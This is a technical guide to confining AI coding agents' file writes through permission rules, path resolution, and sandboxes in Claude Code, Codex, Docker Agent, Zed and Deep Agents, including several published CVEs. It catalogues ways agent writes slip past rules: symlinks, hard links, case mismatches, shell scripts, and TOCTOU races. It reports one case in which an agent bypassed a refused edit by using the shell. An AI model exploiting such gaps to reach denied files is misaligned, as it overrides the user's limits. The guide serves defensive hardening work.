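| `/path` | Depends on the settings file | `Edit(/notes/**)` | `/home/ana/shop/notes` |
| `path` or `./path` | Current directory | `Edit(./notes/**)` | `notes` under the current directory |

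The single slash is the most likely to mislead, because `/home/ana/notes` is normally an absolute path on Linux and macOS. If Ana denied `Edit(/home/ana/notes/**)` in the shop's settings, the rule would protect `/home/ana/shop/home/ana/notes`, which doesn't exist. In her own settings file, a single slash starts from `~/.claude`, so the same rule would protect `~/.claude/home/ana/notes`, which doesn't exist either. Older guides may add to the confusion, since Anthropic's documentation still described the single slash as relative to the project root in May 2026, without saying that it depends on the settings file.

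A relative pattern can come to match different files during a session. *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a training project with code in one repository and lessons in another, each with a folder called `content`. The code repository's settings denied `Edit(./content/**)` to protect its own folder. When a session started there and then moved to the other repository, the rule applied to the `content` folder in the new location. Claude Code then blocked edits to the lessons, which the session was meant to edit, and no longer protected the code repository's folder. A rule that stopped the agent from reading the code repository's `.env` had the same flaw.

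In project settings, a path with a single leading slash starts from the session's primary working directory. Changing `./content/**` to `/content/**` therefore still leaves the result dependent on where someone starts the session. Bell Main decided to test the change before applying it. For a file on one person's machine, such as Ana's tax records, an absolute `//` path avoids the problem. It suits shared settings less well because her colleagues' home directories have different names.

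The depth at which a pattern matches also depends on the type of rule. Suppose the shop includes a copy of a payment library, with its own code in `vendor/payments/src`. As an allow rule, `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` directory directly under the current one. As a deny or ask rule, it covers a directory called `src` at any depth, including the library's. Both readings are cautious, since the allow rule permits less and the deny rule blocks more. But Ana could easily block more than she meant to. If she denies edits to `config/**`, for instance, the agent can't edit `src/config` either.

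The extra reach into subdirectories applies only to relative patterns with one directory in them. A deny rule for `secrets/**` also protects `vendor/secrets`, but one for `secrets/keys/**` doesn't protect `vendor/secrets/keys`. Ana can start a pattern with `**/` to cover every depth, whichever list the rule is in.

Claude Code allows exceptions inside the deny list. If `Edit(*.env)` comes first and `Edit(!sample.env)` follows, the agent can edit `sample.env` but no other file whose name ends in `.env`. In the reverse order, the exception has no effect. Exceptions also don't affect rules from another settings file, rules that start with `/`, `~/` or `//`, or files inside a directory that another rule blocks as a whole. For example, if a rule denies `secrets/**`, an exception can't allow edits to `secrets/public`.

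### Why an allow rule can't test just any argument

A path rule tests one argument of a tool call, and Claude Code can also test other arguments. For example, its `Agent` tool starts a second agent to handle part of a task, and a deny rule for `Agent(model:opus)` blocks calls that request the Opus model. Claude Code accepts this form only in deny and ask rules because, as Anthropic points out, one safe value doesn't make the whole call safe.

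The logic is simple. Suppose a call has arguments *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, and each has a set of acceptable values *G*₁, …, *G*ₙ. The call is acceptable only if

*a*₁ ∈ *G*₁ and *a*₂ ∈ *G*₂ and … and *a*ₙ ∈ *G*ₙ.

If *a*₁ falls outside *G*₁, the harness can refuse the call without looking at the rest. If *a*₁ falls inside *G*₁, the other *n* − 1 conditions are still open. An allow rule for `Agent(isolation:worktree)` would approve any second agent that works in a separate copy of the repository, whatever its task. As a deny or ask rule, the same test can only make the harness more careful. (The formula leaves out combinations of values that are harmless separately and dangerous together, which make it even harder to approve a call from one argument.)

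A version of the same objection applies to `Edit(/src/**)`, since it doesn't test the text the agent writes. The rule is still useful in an allow list because the path determines which file can change, and Ana has decided to accept any change to the files in `src`. Claude Code also compares paths with dedicated code that accounts for symlinks. The general form compares only the literal text of an argument, so Claude Code doesn't allow it to test `file_path`.

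In Docker Agent, Docker's program for building and running agents, allow rules can instead test any argument, and one rule can combine several conditions. For example, `shell:cmd=ls*:cwd=.` allows commands that start with `ls` when the working directory is the current one. This is more flexible, but whoever writes the rule has to work out which arguments matter.

### Four products compared

Ana's rules would need rewriting for another product, and a literal translation could behave quite differently. The table compares Claude Code with Docker Agent, Zed and Deep Agents, a library from LangChain for building agents.

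| Product | How a rule selects files | Order of checks | If nothing matches | What path rules leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `Edit(/src/**)` in an allow, ask or deny list | Deny, ask, allow | Depends on the permission mode | MCP tools; scripts that open files themselves |
| Docker Agent | `edit_file:path=/home/ana/shop/src/*` in an allow, ask or deny list | Deny, allow, ask | Depends on the safety mode; by default, asks before anything except read-only tools | Any tool the rule doesn't name; files that a shell command changes |
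| Deep Agents | A list of operations, paths and a mode | The order in which the developer wrote the rules | Allows the call | Custom tools; MCP tools; the `execute` tool, which runs commands |
| Zed | A regular expression under each tool's name | Deny, confirm, allow | The tool's default, then the global default, which is to ask | MCP tools; files that a terminal command changes |

When two rules overlap, the order in which the tool checks them matters. Suppose Ana allows edits in the whole shop but wants a prompt for `.github`. Claude Code and Zed check prompt rules before allow rules, so they prompt her. Docker Agent checks allow rules first, so the broader rule approves the edit without prompting her. Docker advises users to narrow the allow rule.

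In Deep Agents, when two rules cover the same file, the one listed first applies. A developer can allow `cart.py` and then deny the rest of `src`, an exception that Claude Code's allow rules can't make. But a broad allow rule at the top overrides any later deny rule for the same files.

In Deep Agents, a list of only allow rules restricts nothing, because the library allows any call that no rule matches. To confine an agent to one directory, the developer has to end the list with a rule that denies everything else. A subagent inherits its parent's rules unless the developer gives it its own, which replace all of the parent's rules, including the deny rules.

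Docker Agent's `restricted` mode denies every call that no rule matches, unless the harness has labelled it safe. Its `autonomous` mode runs every unmatched call. It also overrides ask rules in the agent's own configuration file, so if Ana had written one for `deploy.yml`, she would not be prompted in that mode. Claude Code, by contrast, still prompts for ask rules in `bypassPermissions` mode.

Zed and Docker Agent attach each pattern to a particular tool, the same approach that caused Eisele's hook to fail. Zed has separate tools for editing, writing, deleting, moving and copying files. An example in its documentation for protecting sensitive files denies `.env` only to `edit_file`, so anyone who copied it unchanged would leave `write_file`, `delete_path` and `move_path` at their defaults. One of Docker's examples denies `write_file` in `/etc`, where Linux keeps system settings, but not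 `edit_file`. In Claude Code, a single `Edit` rule covers all the built-in editing tools, though its confusing name is partly why people write `Write(/.env)`.

Docker states that its permissions help prevent accidents and shouldn't serve as a security boundary for agents the user doesn't trust.

### Testing a rule set

Ana can't confirm her rules by reading them, because they can fail silently in so many ways. She has to attempt the writes and see which files change. The safest place to do this is a virtual machine with copies of her files, because a failed test overwrites a file.

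`tax.xlsx` makes a poor test, since `Write` refuses to overwrite binary files whatever the rules are. A text file in the same directory works better. Before starting the agent, Ana records a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if the contents do:

```bash
cd /home/ana/shop
sha256sum src/cart.py .env .github/workflows/deploy.yml \
  ~/.bashrc ~/notes/test.txt > ~/before.txt

# Start the agent and have it try to add a comment to each file.

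sha256sum -c ~/before.txt
```

If she refuses every prompt in Manual mode, the last command should print `FAILED` for `cart.py`, which has changed, and `OK` for the other four. Git's list of changes wouldn't be enough, because it leaves out ignored files such as `.env` and everything outside the repository.

The agent's own account isn't enough either. In Bell Main's case, the edit tool refused a change, and the agent then made the same change through the shell. It reported this, but an agent in another session might not. The checksum would show the change whether or not the agent reported it.

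To check that a rule works, Ana has to find the tool call in the transcript, followed by the harness's refusal. An unchanged file isn't enough, because the model may not have attempted the write. She can then remove the deny rule for `.env` and repeat the attempt. If the harness now prompts her for approval, the rule caused the earlier refusal. If it still refuses, something else is blocking the write, and she hasn't yet tested the rule.

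Zed's built-in checker, "Test Your Rules", shows whether a pattern matches a given input. It would catch a faulty regular expression but wouldn't show that the agent can reach the same file through a tool the user has written no pattern for, so it can't replace testing with an attempted write.

Bell Main's test plan tries each forbidden write from the top of the repository, from a subfolder and from the other repository, using both the edit tool and the shell. Trying the writes from different folders would have exposed the moving rule. The plan also checks that the agent can't edit its own settings or hooks, and that a hook blocks the call when a helper program it needs is missing. In Claude Code, a hook that crashes lets the action go ahead by default.

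Ana should run the tests in every permission mode she uses, and again after each update. *Claude Code の拒否ルールを7つの形で測った* (suwa_nobu, 2026) reports that seven releases of Claude Code between 11 and 24 September 2026 included fixes to permissions. suwa_nobu also tested deny rules written in seven forms and found that four still didn't work as written in the latest version.

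## How can the harness tell which file a path means?

A path rule can use the right syntax and still fail if the harness misidentifies the file a path leads to. The path in a tool call is text, which the operating system resolves to a file when a program opens it. Several paths can lead to the same file, and paths that look alike can lead to different files. If the harness only compares text, it can approve a write to a file that Ana meant to exclude.

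### Where comparing text goes wrong

The simplest error is to confuse directories whose names start the same way. The reference MCP filesystem server, a sample program that Anthropic maintained, lets an agent work with files in directories that the user lists. Harnesses' path rules often don't cover MCP tools, so the server's own check must be correct. Before July 2025, the server checked whether the requested path began with the text of an allowed directory's path. If Ana had allowed `/home/ana/shop`, the server would also have accepted files in `/home/ana/shop-old`, where she keeps last year's version.

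The correction is to compare whole components, the names between the slashes. In Python, the difference is one line:

```python
path = "/home/ana/shop-old/cart.py"

path.startswith("/home/ana/shop")            # True
Path(path).is_relative_to("/home/ana/shop")  # False
```

The official record of the error is *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* in the National Vulnerability Database. According to Beber's *EscapeRoute*, the error was discovered and reported to Anthropic on 30 March 2025 and fixed on 1 July. A second researcher spotted the same comparison in the public source code and reported it in June, according to *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* on the security blog Embrace The Red.

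A path can also contain `..`, which means the directory above, so the harness has to work out where `/home/ana/shop/src/../.env` leads before comparing it with a rule. Deleting `src/..` from the text gives the right answer if the path contains no links. But suppose `src/shared` is a symlink to `/home/ana/lib/common`. Deleting `shared/..` turns `src/shared/../config.py` into `src/config.py`, while Linux follows the link before going up, and opens `/home/ana/lib/config.py`. Windows, by contrast, opens `a/../b` as `b` even if `a` doesn't exist, as Neil (2025) explains in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*.

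A symlink can make a path lead outside the project even if the path contains no `..`. If Ana has put a link called `notes` in the `shop` folder that leads to `/home/ana/notes`, then `/home/ana/shop/notes/tax.xlsx` looks like a project file but is her tax spreadsheet. A stranger's repository can contain such a link too. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025), Codex followed links out of the working directory in its workspace-write mode, which should confine writes to that directory. Running Codex in a malicious repository could therefore overwrite files elsewhere.

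Letter case matters because Windows and macOS normally treat `Cart.py` and `cart.py` as the same file. Cursor protected some sensitive files, including `.cursor/mcp.json`, with a case-sensitive check, so a path with different capitals could pass the check and still reach the protected file. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists the flaw in versions up to 1.6.23, with no known exploitation at the time. According to Lakera, a security company, Cursor 1.7 fixed the flaw by normalising paths and ignoring case when comparing them.

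Ignoring case is safe for a list of protected files, since the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. It would be a mistake in an allow rule on Linux, where `src` and `Src` can be separate directories. An allow rule has to treat case the same way as the file system that holds the file.

Hard links are the most difficult case. A hard link is a second name for a file, with the same standing as the first. Unlike a symlink, it contains no path for the harness to follow, so resolving the path doesn't reveal the other name. If `/home/ana/shop/ideas.txt` and `/home/ana/notes/diary.txt` are hard links to one file, both are canonical paths, and a write inside the project changes a file outside it.

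The file system counts how many names each file has, so a harness can refuse to write to any file with more than one. OpenClaw (2026) offers this check as an option in fs-safe, a library that confines file operations in Node.js programs. It recommends the check only as an additional defence because the check depends on metadata that varies between platforms. The check can also block legitimate edits, because some package managers, such as pnpm, fill projects with hard links to files in a shared store.

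Alternatively, the harness can write the new text to a temporary file and rename that file over the path inside the project. That path then refers to the new text, while the other name still refers to the old contents.

### A check that resolves the path first

A reliable check works out the canonical path before it compares anything. It needs the path from the tool call (`requested`), the directory where the user started the agent (`working_dir`) and the directory in the allow rule (`allowed_dir`).

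```text
1. If requested is relative, put working_dir in front of it.
2. Resolve requested from left to right, following each link and ".."
   as the operating system would. Call the result target.
   Resolve allowed_dir in the same way. Call the result root.
3. If nothing exists under the last name in requested, resolve the
   parent directory and add the name to it to get target.
   If resolving fails for any other reason, refuse.
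4. Split root and target into components. Refuse unless target
   begins with every component of root.
5. Open target, starting from root. Refuse if any component on the
   way is now a link.
6. Write through the open file, without using the path again.
```

Suppose Ana allows writes in `/home/ana/shop`, and the agent asks to write to three files. The first is a new file for discount codes, the second is in last year's shop, and the third is reached through the `notes` link.

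| Path in the tool call | Canonical path | Result of step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| `src/discounts.py` | `/home/ana/shop/src/discounts.py` | Passes |
| `../shop-old/src/cart.py` | `/home/ana/shop-old/src/cart.py` | Refused: the third component is `shop-old` |
| `notes/tax.xlsx` | `/home/ana/notes/tax.xlsx` | Refused: the third component is `notes` |

For `src/discounts.py`, step 1 gives `/home/ana/shop/src/discounts.py`. No file has that name yet, so step 3 resolves `/home/ana/shop/src` and adds `discounts.py`. The resulting path begins with `home`, `ana` and `shop`, as the rule requires. The other two paths fail because their third component isn't `shop`. The `notes` path appeared to be inside the project until step 2 followed the link. The allow rule doesn't apply to either path, so the harness falls back on its other rules and its default.

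The official Python library for MCP has a function, `safe_join`, that does much the same as steps 1 to 4. One difference is that it rejects absolute paths, as Model Context Protocol's *path_security* documentation explains. Python discards the base directory when a program joins an absolute path to it, so joining `/data` and `/etc/passwd` gives `/etc/passwd`. A harness can't reject absolute paths if its own tools use them, as in Ana's first `Write` call.

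Both directories in the check have to come from the user or the settings, because the model can get around the check if it can choose what the harness compares the path with. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-59532* reports that Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could take the writable root from a working directory that the model had supplied. Version 0.39.0 resolves the directory where the user started the session to a canonical path, then sets the limit from that path.

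Step 3 is easy to get wrong because a lookup can fail for harmless reasons or serious ones. The reference filesystem server had a second flaw in this step, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists separately from the prefix error. According to Beber, who traces the flaw through the code, the server raised an error when a link led outside the allowed directories. But the code that caught the error was written for new files, so it went on to check the directory containing the link. That directory was allowed, so the server accepted the path.

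To fix this, the harness should check the parent only when the system reports that the file doesn't exist. Any other error should stop the write. If the path is a link to a missing file, the lookup also reports that no file exists, but opening the link for writing could create a file wherever it leads. Step 3 therefore applies only when nothing, not even a link, has that name. Version 2025.7.1 of the server fixed both published flaws.

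### The gap between checking and opening

The first four steps establish where the path led at one moment. If the harness then passes the path to an ordinary function for opening files, the operating system resolves it again and may reach a different file. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error. SEI's *FIO45-C. Avoid TOCTOU race conditions while accessing files*, part of a coding standard from Carnegie Mellon University, attributes it to the assumption that a name refers to the same file both times.

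Neil thinks checking a path in advance is enough when attackers have no access to the local file system. That exception doesn't apply to an agent with a shell, which can create links and start programs that keep running during later tool calls. Approval prompts also make the time between the check and the write much longer. If the harness checks a path and then waits two minutes for Ana's answer, a link that changes in the meantime could send the write she approved to a different file.

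Checking a path repeatedly isn't a dependable solution. Tsafrir, Da Silva and colleagues (2008) report that Dean and Hu proposed a defence meant to make a successful attack very unlikely, and that Borisov and colleagues defeated it soon afterwards. Tsafrir and colleagues blame the file system interface for making programs prone to these errors.

A better solution is to stop relying on the path after the check. When a program opens a file or directory, the operating system gives it a handle, called a file descriptor on Linux and macOS. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* explains that the handle stays attached to the same file or directory whatever happens to the path. The harness can open the allowed directory when the session starts, keep the handle, and open each file relative to it.

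The starting point alone doesn't confine the path. The usual function for this, `openat`, still accepts absolute paths, relative parts that lead out of the directory, and links that do the same, according to a proposal from Go, the programming language project. Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, which lets the program restrict how the system resolves the path. For Ana's fix to `cart.py`, the call might look like this, where `shop_fd` is the handle for `/home/ana/shop`:

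```c
struct open_how how = {
    .flags   = O_WRONLY,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS,
};
fd = syscall(SYS_openat2, shop_fd, "src/cart.py", &how, sizeof(how));
```

With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, an `openat2` call fails if any part of the path leads outside the given directory (Linux man-pages, *openat2(2)*). Linux enforces this while opening the file, so there is no earlier check that a change to the path could invalidate. If directories move during the lookup and Linux can't rule out an escape through `..`, the call fails and the program can try again.

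That option alone would still let a link in the shop lead to `.env`, which is also in the shop, even though Ana has denied it. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` prevents this by making the call fail if any component of the path is a link. The canonical path from step 2 contains no links, so it opens normally unless someone has added a link since the check. An older option, `O_NOFOLLOW`, tests only the last component and would miss a link earlier in the path.

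Neither option detects hard links, and both permit bind mounts, which make one directory appear inside another. Creating a bind mount normally requires administrator rights. The Linux man-pages describe another option, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`, that blocks bind mounts. Operating systems can also have bugs in this feature. FreeBSD's first version had one that made it insecure, and FreeBSD 13 introduced a replacement.

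Not every programming language offers these functions. Since version 1.24, Go has had a type, `os.Root`, that confines file operations to a directory, but Neil warns that it remains open to this kind of race when it runs on Node.js, which lacks the `openat` family. The reference filesystem server also runs on Node.js. On Linux and macOS, OpenClaw works around the problem by having a Python program carry out some of the operations. Without that program, fs-safe checks after a write that it reached the intended file, but by then the wrong file may already be damaged.

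### How Claude Code handles symlinks

When a path goes through a symlink, Claude Code tests both the path the model requested, *r*, and the path it resolves to, *c*. If *A* is the set of paths that an allow rule covers and *D* the set that a deny rule covers, then in Anthropic's description:

- the allow rule applies only if *r* ∈ *A* and *c* ∈ *A*
- the deny rule applies if *r* ∈ *D* or *c* ∈ *D*.

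Both tests follow from the requirement that a write goes ahead under an allow rule only if both paths are allowed and neither is denied. A deny rule therefore applies if *r* ∈ *D* or *c* ∈ *D*. The requirement is strict because Ana may lose her passwords if a deny rule fails to apply, whereas she may only have to answer an extra prompt if an allow rule fails to apply.

The deny test checks both the requested path and the resolved path because checking only one would miss some links. If `settings.txt` is a link to `.env`, only the resolved path matches Ana's rule for `.env`, whereas only the requested path matches if `.env` is itself a link to `/home/ana/secrets/shop.env`.

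For an allow rule, testing the resolved path keeps permission for the shop from extending through the `notes` link to Ana's tax records. Also testing the requested path is stricter than a path rule needs to be. If a link on Ana's desktop leads into `src`, a write through it would land in a directory she has allowed, but Claude Code still doesn't apply the allow rule. The link itself is outside what her rule covers, and another program could later point it elsewhere.

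If the requested path is itself a symlink, the `Edit` and `Write` tools refuse to write and direct the model to the link's target. The model can then request the target by its own path, and the harness checks that call as usual.

A write can still pass through a linked directory, such as `notes`. If the write would land outside the working directories and no allow rule approves it, auto mode prompts Ana instead of leaving the decision to the classifier. A direct request for `/home/ana/notes/tax.xlsx` goes to the classifier, so Claude Code applies a stricter check to the misleading path than to the plain one. The prompt shows the resolved path, so Ana can see that the file is in her notes and not in the shop.

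The file tools also refuse a path that they can't resolve, such as one whose links form a loop. When a tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location the harness checked. This catches any change that happens while Ana is reading the prompt.

Claude Code needed several fixes to its handling of symlinks. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) describes deny rules that ignored symlinks, so the agent could reach a denied file through a link to it. Version 1.0.120 corrected this, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025). Four months later, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) reported that versions before 2.1.7 could still read denied files through links.

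Until version 2.1.268, a deny rule whose path went through a linked directory did not protect the directory's real location. On macOS, for example, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, so a rule for `/etc` left `/private/etc` unprotected. Ana should therefore add two cases to her tests: a link in the project that leads to a denied file, and a denied directory that she normally reaches through a link.

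## How can the limit hold for shell commands and other programs?

The harness can check the path before `Edit` or `Write` changes a file. But when the agent runs a program through the shell, the program opens the files itself, and the harness can check only the text of the command.

Suppose the shop contains a script, `tools/setup_dev.py`, that prepares a new programmer's machine. The agent notices that a setting is missing and runs `python3 tools/setup_dev.py`. The script creates a new `.env` from a template, which replaces Ana's passwords with placeholders, and adds a line to `.bashrc`, her shell's start-up file. Her deny rule for `.env` doesn't apply because nothing in the call matches it. The agent was only running the project's own code, not trying to evade the rule. Shell commands that escaped the rules on file tools were the most common guardrail failure in the reports that Zhong and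 colleagues collected.

### Why the command's text isn't enough

The harness could also scan the script for file names. That would catch the paths in a simple script, but programs often work out a path while they run, from a setting, an environment variable or another file, and they also start other programs. Even the command that runs Ana's tests executes whatever code the test files contain, and the agent may have just written some of that code.

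Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide from a program's code whether it will ever write to a given file. A checker can still be safe if it treats every uncertain case as a possible write, but it will then refuse a lot of harmless work. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) describes this problem for tools that take a path as an argument. An analysis that considers every possible run has to assume that such a tool could write anywhere, so it would reject the tool even if every actual call stayed in the workspace.

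The path is certain only when the program calls the operating system to open the file. At that point, the operating system can enforce a limit on any program, however the agent started it.

### What Claude Code checks in a command

Claude Code looks for file names in shell commands. According to Anthropic, it applies `Edit` deny rules to file commands it recognises, such as `sed` and `tee`, and to redirection targets. If the agent runs `echo "DEBUG=1" > .env`, the harness treats the redirection as a write to `.env`, and Ana's rule blocks it. An allow rule for a command doesn't extend to the file that receives its output. If Ana has allowed `git commit`, the harness still checks where a `git commit` command redirects its output.

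The harness also splits a compound command into parts. The command can run without a prompt only if every part has permission, and a deny or ask rule applies if it matches any part. Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. It also asks if a command changes directory before redirecting output and the harness can't tell which directory the output would go to.

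These checks don't apply to a script that opens files itself, so Anthropic directs users to the sandbox if they want a limit on all processes. Similarly, a deny rule that names a command covers the form Claude usually writes, but Anthropic says it isn't a security boundary around the program, because the same program can be run in another form.

Allow rules for commands can also permit more than they appear to. Some development tools run whatever command follows their name, so a rule such as `Bash(devbox run *)` lets an agent run any command through `devbox run`, including one that deletes the directory.

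In Manual mode, Ana would probably get a prompt before `setup_dev.py` ran. But the prompt would show her the same command the harness has, so she would have to open the script to find out what it writes.

### How a sandbox enforces the limit

A sandbox allows or blocks each write when the program attempts it. Codex uses a sandbox by default. Suppose Ana starts Codex in workspace-write mode in `/home/ana/shop`, and the agent runs the setup script.

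1. Codex works out the writable roots. By default, these are the directory where Ana started it and temporary directories such as `/tmp`.
2. It translates them into a policy that the operating system can enforce.
3. It starts Python under that policy.
4. If the script starts other programs, they inherit the same limits and can't remove them.
5. The script opens `/home/ana/shop/.env` for writing. The file is under a writable root, so the kernel, the core of the operating system, permits the write.
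6. The script opens `/home/ana/.bashrc` for writing. The kernel refuses, and Python reports an error.
7. Codex returns the error to the model, which can continue without that change or ask Ana to let the command run outside the sandbox.

The policy therefore saves `.bashrc` but not `.env`, and it does so without anyone having read the script.

The kernel applies the limit as it opens the file, so the sandbox also avoids most of the path problems that a harness has to solve. For example, if the script writes through the `notes` link in the shop, the write fails because `/home/ana/notes` isn't under a writable root.

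OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes this boundary from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. Ana can set the two separately. If she turns off approval prompts but keeps workspace-write mode, a command that needs to write outside the boundary fails without prompting her.

### Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock

Each operating system needs its own form of the policy. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a separate driver for each platform that turns the same writable roots into restrictions the kernel can enforce.

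On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, which is built into the operating system. Codex writes a profile that lists what a program may do and passes it to the `sandbox-exec` command, which starts the program under that profile. Codex can generate a different profile whenever the limits change.

On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the file system. For Ana's script, a simplified version would look like this:

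```bash
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --dev /dev \
      --bind /tmp /tmp \
      --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
      --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/.git /home/ana/shop/.git \
      python3 tools/setup_dev.py
```

The first option makes the whole disk visible but read-only. The `--bind` options then mount `/tmp` and the shop again with writing enabled. The last option makes `.git` read-only again, which works because later mounts cover earlier ones. The script can still read `.bashrc`, but any attempt to change it fails as it would on a read-only disk.

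A sandboxed command can still write to a file outside the shop through a hard link that already exists inside it, because the kernel checks only the mount that the path goes through. The command can't create such a link itself, because Linux refuses to make hard links from one mount to another.

Codex previously used Landlock to restrict file access on Linux and seccomp, which filters the requests a program can make to the kernel, to block network access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). With Landlock, a process gives up the right to write outside listed directories without needing a separate view of the disk, and the programs it starts inherit this restriction. But Landlock's rules only grant access, so permission to write in `/home/ana/shop` includes `.git`. Excluding `.git` is awkward with Landlock but takes only one more mount with Bubblewrap.

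By May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* listed bubblewrap with seccomp as Codex's default sandbox on Linux. Bubblewrap relies on a kernel feature called user namespaces, which some Linux distributions restrict for ordinary users. Codex warns at startup if bubblewrap is missing or if Codex's built-in substitute can't use user namespaces.

### Restricted tokens on Windows

Windows has no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users of Codex originally had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give Codex full access.

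OpenAI's engineers considered and rejected three existing Windows features. AppContainer suits apps whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run any tool a programmer has. Windows Sandbox starts a disposable virtual machine, but Codex needs the user's actual files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include the feature. Using integrity levels would have meant marking the workspace as low-trust, which would have opened it to every low-trust process on the machine.

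They built a sandbox from two basic Windows features. A security identifier, or SID, is the identity to which Windows attaches permissions. It usually stands for a user or group, but a program can create one that stands for neither. An access list records who may do what with a file or folder. Codex creates a SID called `sandbox-write` and adds it to the access list of each writable root, with permission to write there.

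Codex then starts each command with a write-restricted token. A token holds a process's identity, and this kind makes Windows perform a second check on every write. In the first version of the sandbox, a write to a file succeeded only if both of these conditions held:

- the user's own account may write to the file
- at least one of `sandbox-write`, the current login session and the group Everyone may write to it.

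If Ana used Windows, her account could write to both `cart.py` and `tax.xlsx`, so both writes would pass the first check. The access list for the shop would include `sandbox-write`, so a write to `cart.py` would also pass the second. The list for her notes wouldn't normally include any of the three, so a write to `tax.xlsx` would fail. If a folder let everyone on the machine write to it, writes there would pass both checks, even outside the project.

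This arrangement handled files well, but it couldn't reliably block the network. Codex set environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address, but programs could ignore them. Windows Firewall can block a particular user but can't match an identity such as `sandbox-write`. The current version therefore creates two local users, one of them blocked by the firewall, and runs each command as one or the other. Setup now requires administrator rights. The new users also need permission to read folders such as Ana's profile, which Windows normally hides from other accounts.

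Access lists are slower to change than a Seatbelt profile because Codex has to edit permissions on the real folders. Wiesen says applying them can take a long time in a large project.

### What Codex keeps read-only inside the workspace

Codex protects the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` directories in each writable root, along with everything under them. OpenAI describes `.codex` and `.agents` as protected when they exist as directories. In some repositories, `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, and Codex protects that directory too.

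This keeps a sandboxed command from installing a Git hook or loosening the limits on a later session. But `git commit` also has to write to `.git`, so it fails inside the sandbox, and the agent needs approval to commit its work.

The list is much shorter than Claude Code's. By default, the sandbox doesn't protect `.env` or `.github/workflows`, for example. Ana can define a permission profile that stops the agent from reading `.env`, though the shop's tests may need to read it.

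### What the two sandboxes cover

Claude Code's sandbox has similar mechanics but a different scope. It is off by default, and users turn it on with the `/sandbox` command, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains. Shell commands can then write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, except for protected paths. Here is how the limits on writing apply in each product when its sandbox is on:

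| What changes the file | Claude Code | Codex in workspace-write mode |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tools | Permission rules, outside the sandbox | Writable roots; asks before writing elsewhere |
| Shell commands and programs they start | Sandbox | Sandbox |
| MCP servers | Permission rules on the tool call; the server itself runs unsandboxed | Approval for some calls; the server needs its own limits |
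| Shell commands on native Windows | No sandbox | Sandbox |

Hooks, status-line commands and the extensions called mods also run outside Claude Code's sandbox. So do any commands Ana has listed as exceptions and, in most sessions, the commands she types herself.

Claude Code's file tools and its shell commands follow different limits, so Ana has to make sure the two agree. Her deny rule for `.env` works for both because Claude Code merges paths from its permission rules into the sandbox policy. With the sandbox on, `setup_dev.py` couldn't overwrite her passwords. But the file tools ignore any path she blocks only in the sandbox's settings.

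Other kinds of rule don't carry over as well. The operating system can only permit or refuse a write, so it can't prompt Ana about `deploy.yml`, as her ask rule does for the file tools. Her allow list doesn't narrow the sandbox either. In `dontAsk` mode, the file tools can change only `src` and `tests`, but a sandboxed command could still change `requirements.txt`, because that file is in the working directory. An `Edit` deny rule for `requirements.txt` would prevent this. In general, Ana should write any firm limit as a deny rule on `Edit`, and test it with both a file tool and a script.

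By default, commands in either sandbox can read most files on the machine, including Ana's tax records, and those in Claude Code's sandbox can also read SSH keys and cloud credentials. Both products restrict network access so that a command can't easily send what it reads to someone else.

### Sandboxing an MCP server

Neither shell sandbox covers MCP servers, so a bug in the spreadsheet server or a wrong path from the model could still damage any file Ana can write to.

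According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI MCP Sandbox-State Metadata*, Codex has been able to send a server the sandbox's state along with a tool call since version 0.125.0. A database tool could then offer a preview when Codex is in read-only mode, where it would previously have attempted the change. However, this doesn't restrict a server that ignores the information. Codex also asks for approval whenever a tool is marked as destructive, but the server supplies that label.

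To enforce a limit, Ana can start the server itself inside a sandbox. The package behind Claude Code's sandbox is open source and includes a launcher called `srt`, which runs other programs under the same kind of policy. A code sample on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, starts a file system server this way. For the spreadsheet server, the configuration might be:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "sheets": {
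      "command": "srt",
      "args": ["--settings", "/home/ana/sandbox/sheets.json", "sheets-server"]
    }
  }
}
```

The file `sheets.json` would list the directories where the server may write. Ana should keep it outside the shop, because an agent that could edit it could loosen the server's limits. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) likewise uses an MCP server as an example of a program to run with `codex sandbox`. Sandboxing works only for servers on Ana's machine. Her operating system can't restrict a server on someone else's machine, but that server has no direct access to her disk.

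One policy for the whole server can be too coarse, because a user may want the server to write to `.bashrc` for one request but not for the next.

### Limits inside the tool

Adam and colleagues propose putting the limits inside the server's code. They call what a tool does besides its stated job its effects. In their example, a tool called `write_file` writes a file but also sends usage data over the network, which its description doesn't mention.

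In one design, an automatic analysis of a tool's code lists every kind of effect the tool could have, such as writing files or using the network. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox that accepts a policy with every call. The analysis then confirms that the code has no unwrapped effects and never alters the policy it receives. Before each call, a program on the user's side compares the list with the user's policy. It either blocks the call or sends it on with limits, such as allowing the tool to write only in `~/workspace`.

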